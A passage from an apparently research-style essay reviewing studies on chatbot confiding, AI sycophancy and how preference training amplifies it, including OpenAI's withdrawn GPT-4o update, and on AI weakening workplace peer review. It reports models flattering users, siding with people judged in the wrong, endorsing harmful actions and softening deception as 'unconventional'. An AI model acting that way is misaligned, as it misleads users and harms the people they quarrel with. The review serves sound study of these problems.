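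The third study is the most relevant to people who have somebody to turn to. Each of the 592 participants described a personal situation and named the friend, relative or partner they would normally ask about it. They then discussed the situation with a chatbot and said how they expected a conversation with that person to go. After talking to the sycophantic chatbot, participants expected to need slightly more effort to make the other person understand (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (d = 0.26). Both effects were somewhat larger when the person was a friend or relative rather than a partner.

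Feeling that he has talked enough could stop the man with the restaurant plan from mentioning it to his sister. But Ibrahim and colleagues did not check whether participants later had such conversations. When the worry is small, feeling this way may also just mean that the problem is solved.

### Three weeks of advice

In the fourth study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, choosing from 16 topics. Each topic involved something possibly unwise that the user had done or was considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The table compares the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one.

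| Outcome | Result with the sycophantic chatbot | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the chatbot as advisers | 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51, against 5.70 with the neutral chatbot | 0.20 |
| Time spent with others | No clear difference | −0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No clear difference | −0.08 |
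| Intellectual humility | No clear difference | 0.01 |

An effect size of 0.2 is small. In a randomly chosen pair with one participant from each group, the one with the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the chatbot had no effect. Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure, so this result is more likely to be due to chance than a result for one of the study's main outcomes. Of the four main outcomes, only the preference for AI or people as advisers clearly changed.

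Participants apparently became less satisfied with people without feeling any less understood by them. With the neutral chatbot, participants felt 0.56 points more understood by people than by the AI, but with the sycophantic chatbot they felt only 0.13 points more understood by people. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that this narrower gap accounts for 41 percent of the drop in satisfaction. That estimate is less certain than the drop itself, because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random but could not assign how understood participants felt.

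Another explanation may be that a sycophantic chatbot turns users against the people they have quarrelled with. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment with 1,099 participants and found that one conversation did not make them blame the other person more. Repeated conversations might still do so.

The shift was also no larger among people with weak social ties, so it is less likely to be a problem only for isolated people, who may have had nobody else to confide in.

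The group without AI is of limited use as a comparison because its members filled in only the first and last surveys, while the other participants answered questions about advisers, satisfaction and time with others every week. The main comparisons are therefore between two chatbots. If both had reduced the time people spent with friends by an hour a week, the difference between them would still have been zero.

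The paper's title also slightly overstates the evidence. After a single conversation, participants expected talking to people to take more effort, but nobody measured whether it became more effortful over the three weeks.

The effects could be smaller in daily life, because the researchers picked topics on which flattery was likely to matter and compared the agreeable chatbot with an unusually neutral one. They could also be larger. Many commercial chatbots remember what users tell them, unlike the ones the researchers used, and may seem more understanding as a result. Users may also seek out agreeable chatbots.

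### What people would lose by switching

Even a complete switch to machines would matter less if they did as much good as people do. In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) tested whether they do with 296 first-semester university students, many of whom would have left old friends behind. Every day for two weeks, some students texted a randomly chosen first-year student, some texted a chatbot called Sam, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Li had used research on relationships to design Sam to be consistently supportive.

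UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted another student became less lonely, and that using the chatbot did no better than journaling. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the reduction in those students' loneliness at around 9 percent.

The experiment suggests that a student who texts a chatbot instead of a classmate misses out on a modest reduction in loneliness, but that replacing a journal with a chatbot loses nothing on this measure. It does not show that chatbots displace people, because the researchers decided whom each student would text.

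The researchers also spared both students the hardest part of making a friend, which is the first approach. Both had agreed to take part, so neither had to wonder whether a message was welcome. Outside the study, a lonely student has to approach a stranger without that assurance. The student may choose a chatbot even if a classmate would do more good, because the embarrassment comes at the start and the benefit takes days to appear.

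### Character.AI users

Trials that last a few weeks may miss changes that build up slowly, so longer surveys are useful even though they cannot establish causes. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters, including friends, mentors and romantic partners. Of these adults, 237 also shared their chat histories.

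Only 11.8 percent said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots, but 51 percent described their relationship with one in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Those who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users, and the difference was larger among those who disclosed more. But people who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being once the researchers accounted for companionship.

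Zhang and colleagues asked participants how many friends and relatives they could talk to about private matters, a rough measure of how many people were available to them. Participants with fewer confidants were slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and they disclosed more to chatbots. The link between companionship use and low well-being may therefore partly reflect a lack of confidants. Chatbot companionship did not seem to make up for that lack, which was associated with lower well-being to about the same degree whether or not people used chatbots as companions.

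*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 chatbot users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Among the 331 who still used Character.AI, the number who described their chatbot as some kind of companion had risen from 173 to 217. People who reported more intensive chatbot use in the first survey tended to report disclosing more to chatbots in the second.

In the second survey, heavier users also reported spending less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Displacement would produce this pattern, but the links were weak. The standardised coefficients for in-person time were between −0.14 and −0.17, where −1 would be a perfect negative relationship.

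A more serious problem is that this result relies on measures of chatbot use and in-person time that both come from the second survey. Displacement would mean that in-person time fell, but the analysis has no earlier figure to compare against. Suppose a man moved to a new city between the surveys and lost touch with his friends. He might talk to Character.AI more because he sees fewer people, and his answers would look the same as those of a man who stayed home to talk to the chatbot.

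Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not complete the second survey. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically in part of their analysis, but the correction may not have accounted for the people whose social lives had changed most if they were also the hardest to reach.

### Small shifts in what people say

The two trials provide reasonable evidence that confiding in AI changes attitudes. People who talked to ChatGPT about personal matters became more willing to do it again and less likely to name a human as someone to turn to. People who talked to a sycophantic chatbot came to see it as a closer rival to friends and family. Different teams found these shifts using different questions, so question wording is less likely to explain either result.

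The evidence that people confide in one another less is much weaker. Neither trial found a difference in socialising, but everyone in both was using AI. The trials also lasted only three or four weeks, and friendships usually fade more slowly than that. The Character.AI follow-up found that heavy users spent less time with others, but it cannot show whether the heavy use came first.

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that small effects can add up across hundreds of millions of users. In the trial with OpenAI, the share choosing a human fell by 8.8 points more in the personal group than in the non-personal one. If the same happened to the one in ten American adults who use chatbots for emotional support, roughly 1 percent of all American adults, or more than two million people, would stop naming a person as someone they would talk to about personal issues. That would be a small change in the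 country's habits, and some of those people would probably still call a friend when something went badly wrong.

### A trial that could settle it

The best single measure would be the share of personal problems that people tell to at least one other person within a week. Time spent with others is a poor substitute, because a student who stopped going to lectures could see her friend as often as before without mentioning it.

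Researchers could recruit people who do not yet confide in AI and follow them for a year. They would ask half to use a chatbot for personal matters whenever they liked, and the other half to use it only for impersonal ones. For one week each month, participants would note each evening what was troubling them, and a week later record whom they had told. With permission, the researchers could check these reports against records of calls and messages, or ask participants' friends.

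Suppose the first group takes 30 of every 100 problems to the chatbot and shares 55 with another person, while the second group shares 60 with another person. Displacement would then account for about 5 of the 30. The other 25 would be problems that people shared with both, or would otherwise have kept to themselves. If the first group instead shared 65 with another person, the chatbot would have encouraged them to open up, perhaps by letting them rehearse.

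A year would be long enough for the novelty to wear off and for most people to have at least one serious problem, but it would make the trial expensive. If each person reported only one problem, detecting a fall from 60 to 55 percent would take about 1,500 people in each group. The trial would need fewer people if each reported several problems, but more if some dropped out. If people dropped out at the same rate as in the Character.AI follow-up, the researchers would have to start with more than 8,000. An AI company could easily recruit that many users, though it would have an interest in the result.

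### Reminders to talk to someone

Shi and colleagues suggest that when a conversation turns emotional, the AI could encourage the user to contact other people as well. Zhang and colleagues propose that chatbots detect distress and redirect users to qualified human support. Neither team tested its proposal. Ibrahim and colleagues also leave testing warnings and prompts that make users reflect to future work. The finding that support resources were associated with less interest in talking to a human is no reason to reject reminders, because the people who received the most resources were probably those in the most trouble.

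A company could run a simpler test than a year-long trial by randomly showing some users a reminder after an emotional conversation, then asking both groups a week later whether they had talked to anyone about the problem. The decision rule suggests the wording would matter. "Consider talking to a friend" does nothing about the embarrassment (J) that kept the user from talking to one. A reminder that people usually react more kindly than expected might help, as similar information did in the experiment on admitting a lie.

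A chatbot could also help with the first step, for example by asking which friend the user trusts most and offering to draft a message. This might work better for someone who feels awkward than for someone with good reason to be afraid. The gay teenager whose family considers homosexuality a sin could be worse off if a reminder persuaded him to tell his parents. Researchers who only counted how many people made contact would count his case as a success, so they should also ask users a month later whether they regretted reaching out.

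## Does the preference reward flattering models

A reminder to call a friend may do little good if the chatbot has just told the user that her friend is in the wrong. Companies train chatbots partly on what people like. If people who turn to machines to avoid judgment also favour machines that agree with them, their choices could make later models more flattering. But a reply can spare someone's feelings without agreeing with her, so it matters whether people are rewarding tact or agreement.

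### Kind replies and agreeable ones

Suppose the woman from the birthday dinner tells a chatbot that her friend went quiet after the story and has not answered a message since. She thinks she did nothing wrong and asks whether the chatbot agrees. Here are four possible replies.

| | Agrees with her | Disagrees with her |
|---|---|---|
| Nonjudgmental | "It was a party and you meant well. You have nothing to apologise for." | "Jokes are easy to misjudge. I think this one hurt her, and a short apology would help." |
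| Shaming | "You did nothing wrong. It's pathetic that you're still fretting about it." | "What kind of person jokes about a friend's divorce? Apologise." |

If the story hurt the friend, both replies that agree are sycophantic, even the rude one. The same agreement would be correct if the friend had asked her to tell the story and went quiet because she felt ill. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into its measure of sycophancy. A chatbot given only one person's account may lack the information to tell which case applies, and its reply can say so.

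Models can disagree kindly. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) compared how six commercial models responded to users making premature decisions. In one example, a distressed user wanted reassurance from Anthropic's Claude Opus. The reply praised the user's conviction, declined to call the decision a good one, and asked whether the user wanted to go somewhere or only to escape. Of the six models, only Opus became more cautious when users were distressed.

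### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and reported that the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, that figure is an average over two sets of messages. One contained general requests for advice. The other contained posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, limited to cases where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A third set, not included in the average, described harmful or irresponsible actions.

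| Messages | Humans who affirmed the user | Models that affirmed the user |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 39% | 47 points more than humans |
| 2,000 Reddit posts by people judged in the wrong | 0%, because of how the researchers chose the posts | 51% |
| More than 6,000 statements about harmful actions | No human comparison | 47% |

The 49 percent appears to be a difference in percentage points, since no rate can be 49 percent higher than zero. The rates for advice and harmful actions also leave out replies that took no clear side. The typical model took a side on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice, so users would hear open approval less often than the headline figure suggests. A model might still approve implicitly, for instance by helping with a bad plan without commenting on it.

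Models had to give a one-word verdict on the Reddit posts, and a coin toss would also have cleared about half the posters. A better test is whether a model sides with whoever is telling the story. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of posts that described the same conflict from opposite sides. The open models it started with cleared both narrators in 62.9 percent of pairs, compared with the 25 percent expected from coin tosses.

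### After one agreeable conversation

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or said they were wrong. In another, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues report these differences between the agreeable AI and the critical one.

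| Outcome | Imagined conflict | Participants' own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise, make things better or change | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

Participants also trusted the agreeable AI more. The effects remained when the researchers accounted for personality, attitudes to AI and whether participants thought the reply came from a person or a machine.

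However, the researchers had told the critical GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants who preferred the agreeable version may mostly have disliked being condemned. The researchers had also asked participants for ambiguous conflicts, so some may have been right, and the critical version may have persuaded them to apologize when they didn't need to. The experiment shows that a chatbot's stance can influence people, but not how much of the gap comes from flattery and how much from criticism.

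Participants described the two versions as objective at about the same rate. According to Stanford, flattery may be hard to notice because models tend to phrase it in neutral, academic language. For example, one user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a wish to understand the relationship.

### Choosing among three chatbots

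Ibrahim and colleagues used a milder alternative in the last of their five studies. Each of 500 people described a personal situation to the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots from the three-week trial, with three turns per chatbot. The chatbots were unlabeled and had the same instructions about tone.

Most participants (54.6 percent) preferred to keep talking to the sycophantic chatbot, well above the third expected by chance. They were more likely than others to say that their choice understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging chatbot to say that their choice was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that their choice gave the most objective advice.

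Fear of another person's opinion cannot explain this choice, because all three options were machines. People seem to like agreement for its own sake, or because it makes them feel understood. Still, 45.4 percent chose one of the other two, even though the conversations were too short for anyone to act on bad advice and regret it. The neutral chatbot may also have seemed colder, because the researchers had removed its validating language. To separate warmth from agreement, researchers would have to offer two equally warm replies, only one of which agreed with the user.

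### How a small preference becomes a habit

A company can collect preference data by showing people two replies to the same message and asking which is better. It uses these choices to train a reward model, a program that gives each reply a score. The usual method, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that the chance of someone preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

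P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If 60 percent of raters prefer an agreeable reply to one that corrects the user, the formula gives a score difference of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.405.

The company then adjusts the chatbot to earn higher scores. It also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model, because a chatbot that chases the score too hard may start producing strange replies. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this process, which has a simple form when replies come in just two styles:

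new odds of the agreeable style = old odds × e^(difference in scores / penalty weight)

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the exponent is 4.05, so the odds of agreeing multiply by about 57. If the original model agreed half the time, its odds rise from even to about 57 to 1, and the new model agrees about 98 percent of the time.

| Raters who prefer the agreeable reply | New share of agreeable replies, penalty weight 1 | New share of agreeable replies, penalty weight 0.1 |
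|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% |

With a penalty weight of 1, a model that began by using each style 50 percent of the time ends up matching the raters' split. With a weaker penalty, training exaggerates the split, because it favors whichever style scores higher and doesn't reward the model for preserving the minority's taste.

The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned raters' preferences perfectly from unlimited data and that training reaches the best possible result. It also assumes that all agreeable replies get one score and all corrections another. In practice, companies have limited data, add other rewards, such as one for accuracy, and may stop training early.

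Raters' dislike of blatant flattery may do little to stop training from rewarding flattery. Suppose one agreeable reply in ten is so gushing that 99 percent of raters prefer a correction, while the other nine still beat a correction 60 percent of the time. The average score for agreeing is then slightly below the score for correcting, so light training would make the model less agreeable. But with a penalty weight of 0.1, the model would drop the gushing replies, keep the subtler ones that people find harder to notice, and still agree about 98 percent of the time.

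### Whether raters really prefer agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, replies that accepted the mistake scored higher on average than replies that corrected it. When they picked the highest-scoring of several replies, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

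Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of them at Meta, examined human choices in three public collections. In HH-RLHF, paid workers picked the more helpful reply. In Chatbot Arena, website visitors voted between models. In Community Alignment, people in five countries compared replies written to reflect different values. The first column below leaves out pairs in which both replies were equally agreeable. The second covers cases where the user had made a mistaken claim about morality or a relationship, and shows how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one.

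| Collection | Preferred reply was the more agreeable one | Margin for agreement on mistaken moral or personal claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 59% | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 52% | −2.3 |

Two of the three collections come close to the 60 percent in the example. But the first column includes many cases where the user was right, and the more agreeable reply may also have been better in other ways. The second column measures something closer to sycophancy, and there the collections differ. Website visitors strongly favoured agreement, while the raters in five countries leaned slightly against it. So what a model learns depends a good deal on whom the company asks and what it asks them to judge.

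Models may also learn to flatter before anyone rates their replies. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After training on example answers, but before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

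Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may matter more than users' taste. But their models were small, and larger models had written many of the example answers. Those larger models had gone through preference training, so users' taste could have influenced the examples. The amplification in the formula is a risk when a company optimises a model heavily for biased ratings, but it does not explain all the flattery in today's models.

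### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

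OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over the testers' and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said it will block a release over such concerns even when users' ratings look good.

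OpenAI made several changes in the same update, so nobody can say how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. Its early assessment was that each change may have played a part. The case is still useful because the company's two human checks disagreed, and the company followed the one that measured how much people liked the model.

### Training a model to be warm

A company could also make a model sycophantic by trying to make it kind. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o make 3,667 replies from real conversations warmer while preserving their meaning. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the models questions with checkable answers about medicine, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

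The warm models gave wrong answers to plain questions more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap rose to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer and 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad. Warm models may therefore be most likely to give wrong answers to the people who most need a gentle reply.

The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models stayed about as accurate as the originals or improved, so retraining alone did not cause the errors. Instructing a model to be warm also made it less accurate, but the effect was weaker and less consistent than that of training it to be warm.

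Nobody had rewarded these models for agreeing. They may have learned from human writing that warmth and agreement go together, because people often soften the truth to be kind. The researchers suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but they did not test this. The woman from the dinner could then learn that her joke hurt without being told she is a terrible person.

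### Claude's answers and newer models

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) looked for sycophancy in real conversations. From a sample of a million conversations in March and April 2026, the company's software picked out about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Another Claude model judged 9 percent of these to contain sycophantic replies. The share was 25 percent in conversations about relationships and 38 percent in those about spirituality.

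Claude was sycophantic 18 percent of the time when users pushed back against what it had said and 9 percent of the time when they did not. Users pushed back most often about relationships. A user who keeps arguing can therefore get a chatbot to stop disagreeing without rating a response.

Anthropic then invented relationship problems that imitated this pressure and had Claude answer them. A separate copy of Claude graded the answers against the company's written principles. Anthropic later tested its models by having them continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and it also improved on other subjects. Anthropic changed many other things between the two models, so it could not tell how much this training contributed. It also used its own model to grade its own product, although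 staff checked a small number of the grades by hand.

Cheng and colleagues tested models including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash between March and August 2025. Companies have since released several newer generations. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported results for 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. On messages designed to tempt models into agreeing, the rate of unwarranted agreement ranged from 0.18 percent to 47.88 percent. The two studies used different messages, so comparing their rates does not show how much models improved, but the lowest rate shows that a developer can get close to zero on a hard test. Models now differ so much that "AI is sycophantic" is too broad a claim.

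Newer chatbots also remember more about their users, which may undo some of the progress. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user before the message, unwarranted agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles described invented users, and a chatbot's memories of real users may be patchier.

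### Training models to disagree

A direct remedy follows from the formula: subtract points when a model agrees with a false belief. In the example, subtracting 0.405 from the score of such replies would exactly cancel the raters' preference, leaving the model as agreeable as it was before preference training. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of this kind prevents sycophancy from rising while changing the trained model as little as possible. To apply it, a company needs a reliable way to detect when the model agrees with the user and when the user is wrong, which is feasible when the belief concerns a medical fact but much harder when it concerns a quarrel.

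For quarrels, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had a model simulate the other people involved. In the birthday dinner example, these might be the friend and another guest. The model generated several replies and judged whether each person, including the user, would find the reply's stance acceptable. Training then favoured replies that everyone would accept over those that at least one person would reject.

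With this change, models cleared 34.1 percent of the people whom the Reddit forum had judged in the wrong, down from 75.0 percent. They cleared both sides in 26.6 percent of pairs, down from 62.9 percent. A model could get such results by criticising everyone, so the researchers also measured how often it blamed people whom the forum had cleared. The imagined friend is only the model's guess, based on the user's account, and may be more forgiving or more easily offended than the real one.

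Instructions can help too, but *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) found that telling a model not to be sycophantic helps only moderately and can backfire. Having each model consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero in six models, and they still responded to real evidence. That responsiveness matters because a user who pushes back is sometimes right, and *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training against sycophancy can make models worse at changing their answers when they should.

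Companies can also replace human raters with an AI judge, as Anthropic did for relationship problems, but the judge may have the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rules for social harmony rewarded replies that avoided corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on rules that emphasised such values agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, against 36.9 percent when the rules emphasised their opposites. The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble, and values picked at random had mixed effects.

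### Are users failing as a check on models?

People who rate replies act as a human check on the model, and the company relies on them to notice problems. This check probably fails for personal advice. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study trusted the AI that took their side and did not find it less objective. Only the woman from the dinner can rate the reply that excuses her, even though her friend bears some of the harm. Her thumbs-up doesn't show whether she liked the reply's kindness or its agreement with her. And if she went to a machine to avoid being judged, she may take even a gentle correction as judgment and rate it down.

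Users do, however, object to flattery when they notice it. OpenAI says that user feedback was among the signals that led it to withdraw the GPT-4o update within days, and that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The raters behind Community Alignment hardly favoured agreement, and preference training added little flattery in the three open models. Blaming users also understates companies' responsibility, since companies decide which ratings to collect and how much weight to give them.

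Ignoring users carries a further risk. Someone who wants comfort after a funeral can reasonably prefer a comforting reply. If a company overrides users' ratings because it thinks it knows what is good for them, users lose one of their few ways to influence the model, which also weakens a check on the company's own values.

Ratings are probably good evidence of whether a reply was clear, polite and relevant, but poor evidence of whether the user behaved well. A company could use them for the first purpose and rely on something else for the second. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) similarly proposes giving less weight to user satisfaction when it conflicts with a needed correction, while keeping the supportive tone.

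### Asking users again later

Another option is to train on considered preferences, meaning what users would approve of if they knew more and had time to reflect. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the withdrawn update on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

Time alone may not change users' minds about a flattering chatbot. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people kept rating the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful than the neutral one. Someone who never apologises may never find out that an apology would have worked. Users probably need information they lacked when they first rated the chatbot, such as the other person's account.

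Suppose 60 percent of users prefer the agreeable reply at first, but only 35 percent still do after reading what the friend says (both figures are invented). Agreement then leads by 0.405 in the score on the first rating and trails by 0.619 on the second. If the company weights the two ratings equally and keeps the same penalty weight of 0.1, a model that began by agreeing half the time would end up agreeing about 26 percent of the time. To stop agreement from rising, the company would have to give the second rating about 40 percent of the weight.

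Such ratings would be hard to collect. Few users will answer questions about a quarrel they had with a friend last week, and fewer will ask the friend to take part. Users who do ask are probably on better terms with their friends than those who don't. A company could pay a smaller group of people to rate replies after hearing both sides, and train the reward model on their ratings. It would then have to check that the resulting model also works for people whose friends or relatives are cruel, because a cruel person's account may be manipulative.

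Companies also have a commercial reason not to reduce flattery. People in the experiments were more willing to return to the agreeable AI, so a company that corrects its users could lose some of them to one that does not. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acted against sycophancy anyway, perhaps because obvious flattery is embarrassing and makes a chatbot less useful for work. Subtle flattery is less embarrassing, so companies have less competitive reason to remove it. Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher on Cheng and colleagues' study, told Stanford that sycophancy is a safety issue that "needs regulation and oversight". A regulator could start by requiring companies to publish how often their models tell both sides of the same quarrel that they did nothing wrong, which can be measured without deciding who was right.

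## Does asking AI first weaken human checks at work

Flattery does less damage when someone else sees the work. A chatbot may praise a weak sales forecast, but a colleague who reads the forecast before it goes to the client can still object. However, the person who wrote it has less reason to show it to a colleague after asking AI. Similarly, when a junior accountant asks a chatbot how to book client deposits, her colleague doesn't look at her screen and so has no chance to notice that she has the wrong client's file open.

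### The help-seeker's dilemma

Asking a colleague for help exposes an employee to judgment, a problem psychologists call the help-seeker's dilemma. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains that asking a chatbot privately avoids that judgment. It cites a study by Zhai and Qu, which found that employees who sought help from AI felt less indebted and more autonomous than those who asked colleagues, and that this led them to ask AI more often later. It also cites earlier work by Cleavenger and Munyon, in which employees asked for help sooner when they had more anonymity.

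New employees have the most to ask and are still making a first impression. In *AI changes how rookies seek help and adjust at work*, Zhao describes surveys of more than 400 people less than six months into their jobs. Those who mainly wanted to avoid looking incompetent were more likely to ask AI, while those who wanted to stand out as competent were more likely to ask colleagues. A manager may therefore hear fewer questions from anxious newcomers than from ambitious ones. Some of the anxious newcomers might not have asked anyone before AI, in which case AI has not removed a human check.

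Asking a colleague may be safer than employees think. University of Illinois' *How asking for help can benefit (or hurt) your job review* (2021) reports that employees who ask in order to learn how to do a task tend to get better performance ratings. People also undervalue the help because they underestimate how much effort others will make after agreeing to give it, according to HEC Paris' *Why people don't ask for help at work* (2017). In the decision rule, they set J too high and H too low, and both mistakes make them more likely to choose the chatbot.

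### Imagining the same task with and without AI

Chow and colleagues tested whether using AI for a task makes people less inclined to involve a colleague afterwards. They recruited 248 American knowledge workers who used AI at work at least a few times a week. Participants imagined preparing part of a presentation due the same day, while a colleague of similar standing worked on another part. Each participant read about ten versions of this situation, most of which involved AI. For each version, they rated on a five-point scale how much they would value, seek and use the colleague's feedback. The researchers averaged these three answers, which gave 2,444 ratings in all.

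Using AI lowered the average by 0.24 points, but the effect depended on the task.

| Task | Change when AI had helped (points) | Clearly more than chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming new products | −0.41 | Yes |
| Proofreading a draft | −0.26 | Yes |
| Seeking assurance about one's own view of a past project | −0.17 | No |
| Searching for facts about competitors | −0.12 | No |

The proofreading result matters most for catching mistakes, because a second reader is there to see what the writer missed. Brainstorming with a colleague is also a kind of check, since the colleague may know that the company tried the same idea two years ago and lost money.

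Participants' comments suggest that they would ask colleagues less because they needed less help, not because AI spared them embarrassment. One wrote that "I can work with the AI to get what I need". Another expected better ideas from AI than from coworkers. Socially anxious participants were not clearly less willing than others to ask a colleague after using AI. Chow and colleagues did not report whether AI reduced asking more among anxious people than among others, so fear of judgment may still have played some part. But a more capable AI lowers H for everyone, including people who do not fear their colleagues.

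Participants were more willing to ask a colleague after using AI in a workspace colleagues could see than after using it privately. The gap was 0.31 points, larger than the average effect of using AI at all. Half of the AI scenarios involved a shared workspace, so the averages imply that private use lowered willingness by about 0.39 points compared with no AI, and visible use by only about 0.09. Participants said a colleague who could see the conversation would need less explanation and would know they had already tried. In the scenarios, however, the shared workspace had already exposed the problem, whereas real employees might avoid typing an embarrassing question there.

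Scenario ratings also cannot show what people do at work. Nobody in the study had a real deadline or a colleague who had been annoyed by an earlier question. A fall of 0.24 points could mean that people ask much less often, or that they ask just as often but with less enthusiasm. The scenarios contained no mistakes, so the study cannot show whether colleagues would have found any if they had been asked. Chow and colleagues also excluded people who distrusted AI, who might have been keener to get a second opinion.

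### Engineers who ask Claude first

Anthropic's own staff provide evidence from a real workplace, though an unusual one. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They now went to Claude first with questions they used to ask colleagues. One employee sent 80 to 90 percent of their questions to Claude. Another said that with Claude they no longer felt bad about taking up a colleague's time or worried about being judged.

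These figures can exaggerate the loss, because the employee who sent most of their questions to Claude was also asking far more questions than before. Suppose an engineer used to ask colleagues ten questions a week and now asks 40, of which 34 go to Claude. Claude gets 85 percent of the questions, but the number that go to colleagues falls by only 40 percent, from ten to six. About half of those interviewed said their collaboration had not changed. One employee depended on his team 80 percent less, but called the remaining 20 percent crucial and still talked to his colleagues about it.

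A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came to them with questions less often, but thought the junior staff got better answers and learned faster. That may be true of the questions they know to ask. A security engineer recalled a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a very talented junior engineer. Seeing the danger took experience, so a junior engineer given the same solution might have missed it and not thought to ask anyone.

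The interviews also raised what Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". Engineers need coding skills to supervise Claude, but may lose them if Claude does most of the coding. Engineers can also build these skills by asking each other questions, so fewer conversations now could leave fewer capable reviewers in a few years.

Anthropic's staff answered under their own names about their employer's main product, and those with strong opinions may have been the most likely to respond. The models they used are also several generations old. A more recent report suggests that managers noticed the isolation and responded to it. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’*, quotes Fiona Fung, who leads the engineers behind Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Her team had started working with AI agents so much that it introduced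 hackathons and lunches for pair programming, in which two people work at one screen. Fung said she learned something every time she watched a colleague work. The lunches give people a reason to look at one another's screens again, but she did not say whether anyone had caught mistakes this way.

### Why people hide their use of AI

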